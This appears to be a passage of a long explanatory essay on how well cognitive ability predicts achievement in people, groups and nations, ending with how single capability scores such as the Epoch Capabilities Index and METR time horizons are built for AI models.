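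The choice of performance measure matters about as much as the choice of correction. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reanalysed data from Hunter in which ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests of job skills but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. In a hands-on test, a soldier might repair a broken radio while an observer ticks off the steps. Sackett and colleagues point out that such a test measures what people can do when they briefly try their hardest, whereas performance over months also depends on how hard they usually try. A forecaster interested in what people accomplish needs a measure of their usual performance, which ability predicts less well.

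### Education, occupation, income and wealth

In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined longitudinal studies, in which researchers measured people's intelligence first and their success later. After corrections, intelligence correlated about 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. In the studies that Strenze considered best, which tested people before age 19 and recorded their income after 29, the correlation with income was 0.23. The correlations were weaker for outcomes less similar to the tasks on the test.

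How far people get in education also depends on their opportunity to study. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* cites research showing that about 60% of the most able tenth of US high-school graduates went to college in the 1920s, compared with over 90% in the 1960s. It also cites a finding that the overall correlation between test scores and education had stayed near 0.55 since the First World War. In Norway, the correlation weakened across cohorts of men born between 1950 and 1991, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*.

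Much of the effect on income seems to come through education. *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) compared people's ability at age ten with their earnings from 20 to 65, and found that most of the financial return to early ability came from the extra schooling that abler children got. The data covered everyone in the third grade in the Swedish city of Malmö in 1938 (Falch and Sandgren Massih), so it did not depend on volunteers. However, the economy has changed a great deal since then.

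Wealth has an even weaker connection with IQ. Jay Zagorsky (2007) analysed a long-running survey of 7,403 Americans, by then in their forties, and found that IQ correlated 0.30 with income but only 0.16 with net worth. After allowing for other differences between people, each additional IQ point was associated with between $234 and $616 more income a year, but with no detectable difference in wealth. People can earn a lot and still save little, and others inherit money or lose it in a divorce.

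Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in an outcome that the test score accounts for. Many people find another conversion easier to picture. Choose two people at random, and ask how often the one with the higher score also has the better outcome. A coin toss would give 50%. If both quantities follow bell curves, the answer is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π:

| Outcome | Correlation with ability | Variance explained | Higher scorer does better |
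|---|---|---|---|
| Education (Strenze) | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| Job performance (Schmidt and Hunter) | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Occupation (Strenze) | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Job performance (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Job performance (studies from this century) | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Income (Strenze) | 0.20 | 4% | 56% |
| Wealth (Zagorsky) | 0.16 | 3% | 55% |

Suppose Anna has an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, and Ben has an IQ of 100, which is average. If the correlation between IQ and education is 0.56, the chance that Anna has more education than Ben is about 83%. If the correlation between IQ and income is 0.20, the chance that she earns more than he does is only about 61%, compared with 50% for a guess made without knowing their IQs.

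Small correlations matter more for averages than for individuals. If a test's scores correlate at 0.31 with job performance, a company that hires the top-scoring tenth of a large pool of applicants can expect them to perform about 0.54 standard deviations above the average applicant. Even at 0.22 the gain is 0.39 standard deviations, which could be worth a lot of money across thousands of employees.

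These figures describe differences among people at one time, given the schools, firms and technology that existed then, so they don't show what would happen if everyone's cognitive ability rose. If a high IQ helps someone win a promotion or a place at a selective university, someone else doesn't get it, so the individual may gain more than society does. Society could also gain more than the individual, for example when a scientist makes a discovery that others use without paying for it.

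### What else predicts achievement

Sackett and colleagues put their estimates for other ways of predicting job performance beside those of Schmidt and Hunter:

| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the actual work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 |
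| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The best predictors in the revised list are closely tied to a particular job. They partly reflect cognitive ability, because able people learn more about their jobs and often interview better. On the revised figures, a combination of six predictors that included ability had a correlation of 0.61 with performance, and leaving ability out reduced it only to 0.56. On the older figures, it fell from 0.66 to 0.46. These figures are averages, and the correlations vary widely between settings. For ability alone, most were between about 0.13 and 0.49.

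*Conscientiousness*, the tendency to be organised, careful and persistent, is only weakly correlated with cognitive ability, so measuring it adds mostly new information. Its correlation with job performance is 0.21, which is about the same as ability's in studies from this century but lower than ability's in older data. Motivation also affects measured ability, so some people who score badly may not have tried very hard. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* notes that performance on IQ tests can vary with incentives and personality.

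The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that IQ tests leave out *rational thinking*, which includes weighing evidence fairly, judging probabilities and choosing actions that serve one's own goals. Clever people can be just as prone as others to some biases, such as favouring arguments whose conclusions they already accept. People taking an IQ test are given well-defined problems and told to do their best, whereas in ordinary life they must first notice that a problem needs careful thought. Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of these skills in 2016. In their main study, its total score correlated at nearly 0.7 with cognitive ability, so the two overlap heavily. Rational thinking is plausibly part of the ability to achieve goals, but researchers have much less evidence on how well this test predicts careers or earnings than they have for IQ.

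Family background predicts success almost as well as intelligence does. In Strenze's analysis, an index of parents' education, occupation and income correlated about 0.55 with the children's education, 0.38 with the children's occupation and 0.18 with the children's income. One can't simply add these figures to those for intelligence, because children of better-off parents also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Parents may pass on genes that affect test performance, pay for better schooling or introduce their children to employers, and the correlations don't show how much each of these contributes.

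Pay also depends on where people work and when. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm used Swedish data on cognitive and other abilities to examine why finance wages had risen so much. Talent in the industry had not improved, either on average or at the top, and changes in the general return to talent could not explain the rise. Böhm concludes that finance workers captured a growing share of their industry's profits. A researcher who used these workers' incomes to measure their ability would have wrongly concluded that it had improved greatly.

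### Does more ability ever stop helping?

Some people believe that IQ matters only up to a certain level, often put at about 120, and that success beyond it depends on creativity, character or luck. Such a plateau would be the opposite of a threshold. Testing for either requires many very able people and a test hard enough to tell them apart.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed such people in the United States since the 1970s. It found many of them by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam normally taken at about 17. *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, by Lubinski, a leader of the study, compares 12-year-olds who did as well as the average college-bound student with others whose scores were in the top 5%. The first group could cover a full high-school course in three weeks, and the second could cover twice as much. The first group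 later earned doctorates at 10 times the usual rate and the second at 20 times. The higher scorers also produced more patents and publications and had higher incomes.

Ability still predicts achievement within the top 1%, which Lubinski says spans over a third of the whole range of ability. Among people with the same level of degree from similarly prestigious universities, those higher in the top 1% were more likely to produce creative work decades later. Lubinski concludes that "more ability is better", although many other factors matter. The study is good evidence against a plateau in academic and technical careers, but weaker evidence about causes, because children who enter a talent search may also have ambitious parents, and their scores can get them into special courses. The multiples can also mislead. If 1% of the population earns a doctorate, 20 times that rate is still only 20%.

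Large ratios between the success rates of people with different IQs do not imply a threshold either. Suppose IQ and success in some field both follow bell curves and have a linear relationship, with a correlation of only 0.3. The chance of being among the most successful 1% is then about 0.7% for someone with an IQ of 100, 1.7% at 115, 3.5% at 130 and 6.7% at 145. The chance roughly doubles with every 15 points, although each point adds the same amount to expected success. This happens because a small rise in a group's average greatly increases the share of its members who reach the extreme.

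In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested whether the relationship between ability and success is curved, using four long-term studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. They compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. For most outcomes, higher ability went with better results or made almost no difference. On average, a curve explained only about 0.1% more of the variance than a straight line, and most of the curves they found did not reappear in other groups or years. They found no level beyond which ability stopped being useful or became harmful. General samples contain few people at the extremes, so these results are most convincing for people in the ordinary range of ability.

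A Swedish study appeared to show that ability does plateau among top earners. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched the incomes of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with income up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Linköping University (2023) reported that differences in prestige between professions such as accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability. The researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and family background probably play a major role at the top.

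The study's graph shows the average ability of people at each income, not the average income of people at each ability. For example, a town might have 1,000 people who score 9 on a nine-point test and 10,000 who score 7. If 2% of those scoring 9 reach the top income bracket and 4% reach the bracket below it, compared with 1% and 2% of those scoring 7, the top bracket contains 20 people who score 9 and 100 who score 7, and the one below contains 40 and 200. Average ability is 7.33 in both brackets, so the graph is flat, even though people who score 9 are twice as likely to reach either bracket. Such a plateau means that ability does not distinguish the very rich from the merely well-off, but higher ability can still help people become well-off.

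The result may also be specific to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish men, using similar military tests and earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish results are almost identical for the lower 90% of earners. Above that, the Finnish line gets steeper, even though the Finnish records understate the highest wages, which should have made it flatter. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then examined over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, and Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints their summary. In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored on average one standard deviation above men with median earnings. Almost none of the top earners had very low scores, but some high scorers earned very little.

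Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. High earners may have found it easier to take their pay as capital income in one country than in the other, or future high earners in Sweden may have been less motivated during the test. Finland's finer scoring hardly changed the shape of the line, so the coarse nine-point scale is probably not the reason. The larger samples from two countries make a general plateau unlikely, but they can't rule out a real plateau in Sweden.

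The steeper slope in Finland and Norway is not good evidence of a threshold, because it appears when researchers plot people by percentile. Moving from the 50th to the 51st percentile of IQ takes about 0.4 of a point, but moving from the 98th to the 99th takes about 4 points. The slope would therefore steepen somewhat at the top even if every IQ point had the same effect. Terviö's graph of average earnings rank against test rank is nearly straight from the 15th percentile to the 90th, and then only slightly steeper. Individuals at every level also vary widely around these averages. A Finn who outscored three-quarters of the men in the 10th percentile of earnings would score slightly above the median among men in the 80th.

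## What tools, groups and institutions add to individual ability

Two people in the same country share roads, power stations, employers and courts, so comparing their IQ scores doesn't show how much these things help them both. Because of such shared resources, Vinding considers cognitive ability only a modest part of the ability to achieve goals.

### Vinding's argument

The first premise is that a society's achievements depend on machines, energy, accumulated knowledge and cooperation as well as on minds. No one person knows how to make even a pencil, because the job needs tools and skills from many industries. Vinding adds that if all the combustion engines or telephones had vanished in 1950, the economy would have shrunk until people rebuilt them. That makes engines essential, but removing all the engineers would have stopped growth too. Finding a *bottleneck*, an input that limits the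 total result however much the other inputs improve, requires asking what happens when each input increases, not when it disappears.

The second premise is that the other inputs improve at their own pace. A better design for a computer chip is of little use until someone builds the factory and precision machinery to make it. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes the chip-maker Intel as a superhuman intelligence that improves itself. Intel's teams use computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers that help design the next ones. Yet the company did not have runaway growth, and its percentage growth slowed as it got bigger.

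Vinding also points out that human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, while tools and shared knowledge have changed greatly. He makes a similar point about what separates humans from chimpanzees. The historical evidence is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, there were thousands of times more people in 1500 than in 20,000 BC, so the total amount of thinking had grown along with the tools.

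If both premises hold, cognitive ability is one bottleneck among several, and relieving it would soon expose the next. Vinding imagines a million times as many agents suddenly working on better software. They would run short of hardware and energy, and would then still have to expand the whole economy.

### If everyone woke up with an IQ of 200

Individual ability could rise without immediately changing what tools can do. Vinding points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster, power stations would supply no more energy, and machines would waste as much energy as they did the day before.

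An IQ of 200 here just means "far cleverer than anyone now". On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that high, so no test-maker could check what the score means. If everybody reached it, test-makers would reset the average to 100.

On the first morning, doctors with the same equipment would make fewer wrong diagnoses, and hauliers could plan better routes for the same lorries. Over the following years people would design better machines, and Vinding accepts that technology might then grow faster. But he expects physical limits to restrict the gains, because most machines and methods of producing energy already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 40% can become at most 2.5 times as efficient, and one at 15% less than seven times. People could build more machines instead, but the supply of energy and materials for this depends on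 the machines they already have.

The limits on existing machines restrict goals less than they restrict the machines themselves, because a different technology can achieve the same goal. People replaced horses with other technology rather than making horses more efficient. A video call can replace a flight without any improvement in aircraft, and a new source of energy could supply far more power even if electric motors didn't improve. The thought experiment therefore shows a wide gap between cognitive ability and goal-achievement ability on the first morning, but it is a much weaker guide to the size of the gap after 50 years.

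### Two models of progress

In 2022 Vinding turned this disagreement into two deliberately simple models, which he places at opposite ends of a spectrum.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the ability to achieve goals is individual cognitive ability? | Nearly all | A modest part |
| What limits economic and technological growth? | Mainly human cognitive ability | Many things, including cognitive ability |
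| How will machines overtake people in the abilities that matter most for growth? | Suddenly, perhaps within weeks or months | Gradually, over decades or centuries |

Under Model 1, growth explodes once machines surpass people in enough cognitive abilities, because the main obstacle is gone. The economy might then double every few months or even weeks. Vinding thinks this roughly fits the views of the statistician I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Salamon. Under Model 2, machines gradually take over more tasks, as they have for decades, and growth continues much as before. He places Naam, the futurist Max More, the physicist Theodore Modis, the writer Tim Tyler, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher François Chollet under this model.

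Hanson and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, fit neither model. Both expect progress to come from many AI systems and firms, and doubt that a single self-improving system will quickly overtake everyone else. But they also think this wider economy of machines could well grow explosively.

Their position shows that someone can accept some of a model's claims without accepting the rest. For example, someone can believe in many bottlenecks and still expect very fast growth, if machines relieve several of them at once. "Explosive" growth can also refer to very different rates. An economy growing at 30% a year, ten times the recent world rate, doubles in about 2.6 years, whereas one that doubles every two months becomes 64 times larger in a year. Vinding estimates a less than 20% chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year. Growth slower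 than that could still be extraordinary by historical standards.

### Do better minds remove the other bottlenecks?

Machines, laws and companies are products of thought. If everyone became much cleverer, they would keep designing better tools and running better institutions, so the long-run effect could be far larger than the immediate one. Suppose the change raised output by 20% at once and also raised annual growth from 2% to 4%. Output would be about 22% higher after a year than it would otherwise have been, and more than three times as high after 50 years.

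The same reply applies to physical work. It takes about 20 years to raise and train a skilled person, but a factory might make a skilled robot in days. Once robots could do most physical jobs, including building more robots, a shortage of workers would no longer hold back the construction of factories and power stations. Vinding answers that machines already do much of this work and will take over the rest gradually, and that the number of robots in use has been growing by roughly 12% a year, which is fast but not explosive. However, the growth of a technology while it is worse than its rivals is a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt it once it is better. How suddenly robots become good enough at many tasks therefore matters more than how quickly firms buy them now.

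In its simplest form, Model 1 implies that growth should already be speeding up, because computers have long been far better than people at calculation and memory. Vinding counts the slowing of world growth since the 1960s as weak evidence against the model. Supporters can reply that growth will speed up sharply only when machines master particular skills, such as strategic planning or programming. Vinding finds it unclear why these skills should matter so much more than calculation did. But the reply is not arbitrary, because a machine that can only calculate still needs someone to decide what to calculate.

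A better test would look at firms that already have plenty of capable AI. If a chip-maker's output rises almost in step with its use of AI, a shortage of thinking was its main constraint. If finished designs pile up while the company waits for factory space, Model 2 describes it better. Another test is how long it takes to build a new factory or power station. As AI improves rapidly, that time should fall sharply if better minds remove the other bottlenecks, but only slowly under Model 2.

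### Are some groups better at everything?

Cooperation is the easiest of Vinding's other inputs to study in a laboratory. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested groups the way psychologists test individuals. In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks. One factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the scores, and the next largest for 18%. In a second study of 152 groups, with two to five members each, the figures were 44% and 20%. The researchers named the main factor *c*, for collective intelligence, by analogy with g.

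The 43% share is less impressive than it sounds, because with five tasks the first factor must account for at least 20% even if the tasks have nothing in common. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.28, its share is (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or about 42%. After removing what is specific to each task, the factor in the first study accounts for 31%. This doesn't make c weaker than g, since *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) describes a short IQ test for individuals on which the corresponding figure was 30%.

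More surprisingly, a group's c score was only weakly related to its members' intelligence. Over both studies, c correlated 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the highest scorer. In the first study, each group also played draughts against a computer, and its result correlated 0.52 with c but only 0.18 with the members' average intelligence. Woolley and colleagues found higher c scores in groups whose members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and lower scores where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41 with the unevenness of speaking turns). Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the eyes test. However, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, people without conditions such as autism often score near the top of that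 test, which makes it hard to distinguish between them.

In the second study, the extra task was to design a house, garage and swimming pool under strict building rules. Intelligence correlated 0.33 with performance among 63 people who did it alone, but the members' average intelligence correlated only 0.18 with performance among groups. Much of this difference may come from averaging the members' scores. When researchers form groups of three at random, the groups' averages vary about 0.58 times as much as individuals' scores do. If average intelligence affected a group's work exactly as a person's own intelligence affects solitary work, and luck and other influences were just as large, the correlation would fall from 0.33 to about 0.20. The first study also had only 40 groups, so a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5.

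### Replications and the 2021 meta-analysis

Marcus Credé, a psychologist at Iowa State University, and a colleague, Howardson, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor across a wide range of group tasks. Credé told Hunt (2017), in *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork*, that a group's performance depends on too many things, such as leadership and communication, for one factor to predict it. A few groups that hardly try could also do badly at every task, which would produce positive correlations between tasks without any general ability. Woolley's team, however, found that groups' motivation did not predict c, and later defended the factor in Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

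Rowe, Hattie and Hester found a striking split when they reviewed 19 samples. Every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, and every attempt by independent researchers failed at least in part. These failures were of different kinds:

- Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, found no general factor among groups that communicated by computer. Woolley's collaborators did find one in such groups, and *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports that it accounted for 41% of the variance online and 49% face to face. Rowe and colleagues suspect that Barlow and Dennis's tasks, such as choosing students for a university, were poor tests of intelligence.
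- Bates and Gupta found a strong factor, but individual members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. On their results, a clever group is mostly a group of clever people.
- Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors, roughly reasoning and acquired knowledge, fitted better than one. With so few groups, this is only a hint about the true structure.

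Rowe and colleagues also combined the evidence on how well each measure predicts a group's performance on a separate task, and found correlations of 0.26 for c and 0.06 for members' average IQ. But the 0.06 figure comes from five samples, and about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance, which did not concern c, put the correlation for average IQ at 0.28. By the best estimate for each, c and members' average IQ predict group performance about equally well.

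The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), favours Woolley's side. It pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How well the members worked together was the best predictor of a group's score, followed by their individual skill and then the group's make-up. However, Woolley was one of the researchers, and Rowe and colleagues point out that the team pooled only its own studies, about half of them unpublished. The large sample makes the estimates more precise, but it can't explain why other laboratories got different results.

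Woolley's own recent work suggests that a single factor does not fully describe a group's ability. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed 22 studies with the same number of people and groups, and found that the best fit was a hierarchy with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning, similar to the one psychologists now accept for individuals. Two groups with the same overall score could therefore have different strengths.

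These experiments give fairly good evidence that the way people work together affects what they achieve. It is still unsettled whether groups have a general ability distinct from their members' abilities. Most of the groups were also made up of strangers who met for an hour or two, with no budget, no boss and little equipment. A c score doesn't measure the written procedures, specialists and decades of experience that a hospital or an engineering firm has.

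### Does cognitive skill matter more for nations?

The economist Garett Jones, in *Hive Mind*, argues that a country's average cognitive skill affects its residents' incomes far more than their own skill does. Quartz's *Having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you* gives the figures behind this claim. Within a country, one extra IQ point goes with about 1% more income, but between countries, one extra point in the average goes with about 6% more. Two neighbours 15 points apart would then differ in income by 16%, and two countries 15 points apart by a factor of 2.4. Averaging smooths out individual luck, which alone would strengthen the correlation between countries but would not make the income difference per point six times as large.

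Jones proposes five channels that could explain the gap. For example, people who score higher tend to save more, and their savings pay for machines that other people use too. They also tend to cooperate more, which helps governments and businesses work well. In one experiment at Vanderbilt University, business students' test scores made no difference to how well they did when haggling over the price of tin. In another, pairs negotiated a complicated contract for a shop in a new mall, and pairs with higher average scores found more ways to make the deal valuable to both sides.

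Teammates' skill also matters in work where one mistake ruins the product, such as making computer chips. If ten workers each perform one step and each gets it right 95% of the time, only 60% of the chips will work. If one of these workers joins a team whose other nine members are right 99% of the time, 87% of that team's chips will work. The worker is no more skilled than before, but can probably earn more because the new team is much more productive.

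If Jones is right, better minds improve tools and institutions, as Vinding's critics say. Much of the evidence comes from school tests. In 2000 Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko found that international maths and science scores predicted countries' economic performance better than years of schooling did. Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann later studied 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. After allowing for initial income and years of schooling, they found that a country whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points faster each year. Over 40 years, that would make it more than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been.

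International school tests usually draw on large representative samples, but they leave out children who are not in school and cover fewer poor countries. National IQ data are much worse. The best-known collection, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, includes averages based on small, unrepresentative groups, and for some countries it uses scores from neighbouring countries. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies and concluded that Lynn's selection was unsystematic and made the averages too low. Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider ran hundreds of statistical tests in which average IQ still predicted prosperity after allowing for region, religion or openness to trade. But running many tests does not correct errors in the IQ figures, especially if those errors are largest in the poorest countries.

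Causation may also run the other way. Richer countries can afford better food, medicine and schools, all of which raise test scores. Scores in rich countries rose throughout the twentieth century, which shows how much they respond to circumstances. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to account for this by using early test results to predict later growth, and the link remained. They also found that immigrants in the United States who had gone to school in a country with high test scores earned more than other immigrants, while those from the same countries who had gone to school in America did not. This is good evidence that the skills themselves have value, and that the difference isn't just due to some other feature of the home country. But it concerns individual earnings, so it can't confirm that the effect on a whole nation is several times larger.

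Hanushek and Kimko noticed that the estimated effect of skills on national growth was much larger than the estimated effect on individual earnings, and thought that the simple comparison between countries overstated the effect of skills. Good government, for instance, could improve both schools and businesses, which would make skills seem to matter more than they do. Jones interprets the same gap as a sign that skilled people benefit everyone around them. The gap alone is consistent with both explanations.

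The countries that don't fit the pattern suggest that skills are not enough. Jones observes that the poorer countries with fairly high scores are mostly formerly communist, while some rich countries with lower scores have plentiful natural resources. China does well on the tests, and its economy has grown especially fast since Mao Zedong died in 1976. Economic policy changed within a few years of his death, but the cognitive skills of Chinese adults can't have changed much in that time, so the start of the boom must owe a great deal to the new policies.

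## Single capability scores for AI models

The evidence that IQ predicts success at school and work comes entirely from people, whose mental abilities tend to be correlated. A short computer program, by contrast, can reverse a million digits without knowing any words. Researchers can give an AI model an IQ test and score it in the usual way, but they can't assume that the score predicts what it would for a person.

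A commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay criticising a popular measure of AI progress, gives one reason to expect a difference. Working memory, the amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, limits much of human thinking, so it is a fairly good guide to general ability. Aliens with vastly larger working memories might also differ in working memory, but the differences would hardly matter if something else limited what they could do.

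IQ tests also avoid questions that depend on specialised knowledge or familiarity with a language, which makes human abilities look more even than they are. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis expects that IQ tests would be somewhat informative about models, and AI benchmarks about people, but much less than each is about the group it was made for. The IQ scale also doesn't apply to models, because an IQ only shows where someone ranks among people.

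### Do AI models have a general factor?

Epoch AI looked for evidence to support a single capability score for AI models by calculating the correlations between models' scores on 17 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. Epoch AI used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, because scores bunch together as they approach 100%. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model that beats another at mathematics will therefore usually beat it at coding too.

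Part of this pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones know more words, mainly because they are older. Similarly, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any benchmark. Suppose release date accounts for three-quarters of the variance on each of two benchmarks, and the two scores are unrelated among models of the same age. If the scores follow bell curves, their rank correlation will still be about 0.73. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, and adds that many of the correlations are based on only a few models. The correlations are good evidence that successive generations of models improved at nearly everything together, but much weaker evidence that, among models released this month, the best at coding is also the best at mathematics.

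Models also have specialities that a single score misses. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a single score for each model to predict its result on every benchmark. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, but worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on the coding tasks. Some researchers prefer separate scores for separate abilities because of such differences. The single score still predicted most results fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

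### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark can only compare models that find it neither trivial nor impossible. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other extreme, two strong models may both score nearly 100% on an easy test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models across a much wider range. Its formula is

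score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope. It is high if the tasks are all about equally hard, so that a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. It is low if they range from very easy to very hard.
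- *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps every predicted score between 0% and 100%.

Turning the formula round gives the capability that each score implies:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *α*(*C* − *D*).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. For a score of 88% it is ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.99, and for a score of 27% it is ln(0.27 / 0.73) = −0.99. If the benchmark has a slope of 1, the model that scored 88% is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the model that scored 27% is about 1 unit below it, so the models are about 3 units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them about 1.5 units apart.

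Models that take several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Here are three invented models and two benchmarks with a slope of 1:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 88% | Not tested |
| Model Q | 50% | 27% |
| Model R | Not tested | 50% |

Model Q's capability equals X's difficulty, and P's capability is 2 units higher. R's capability equals Y's difficulty, which is 1 unit above Q's capability, so R is 1 unit below P. The formula also predicts that P would score 73% on Y, which anyone could check by running the test.

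Real benchmarks have different slopes, and researchers can estimate them when several models take the same pair of tests. If the log-odds of two models differ by 1 on X and by 2 on Y, Y's slope must be twice X's. Real scores never agree perfectly, so a computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, and they left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

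The data can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

### Reading an ECI value

On this raw scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, and the original GPT-4 scored 1.60. Epoch AI scales its public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the 130 refers to the June 2024 version, one raw unit is worth about 24 index points, which puts GPT-4 at about 125. The most capable models had been gaining about 0.55 raw units, or 13 index points, a year.

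Epoch AI calls the scale linear, so going from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about don't necessarily rise in proportion to the index.

New results can slightly change older models' ECI scores because Epoch AI fits all the data together. A highly specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field. Developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The index may therefore make those models look closer to the leading closed models than they are. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards.

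The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is especially uncertain. When nearly every model scores close to 0%, the scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve, where very different difficulty estimates fit the data almost equally well. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks.

### METR's time horizon

Most people find an ECI of 150 hard to picture. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a more familiar unit, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The formula is

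probability of success = *σ*(*α*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *α* determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and an *α* of 0.7. It has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is only about 30 minutes.

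This is almost the same equation as the ECI's, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty. However, METR measures or estimates each task's difficulty from human working times, while Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the results. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. Experts estimate the times for other tasks. The model makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check for cheating.

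The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its time horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes under the original method. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

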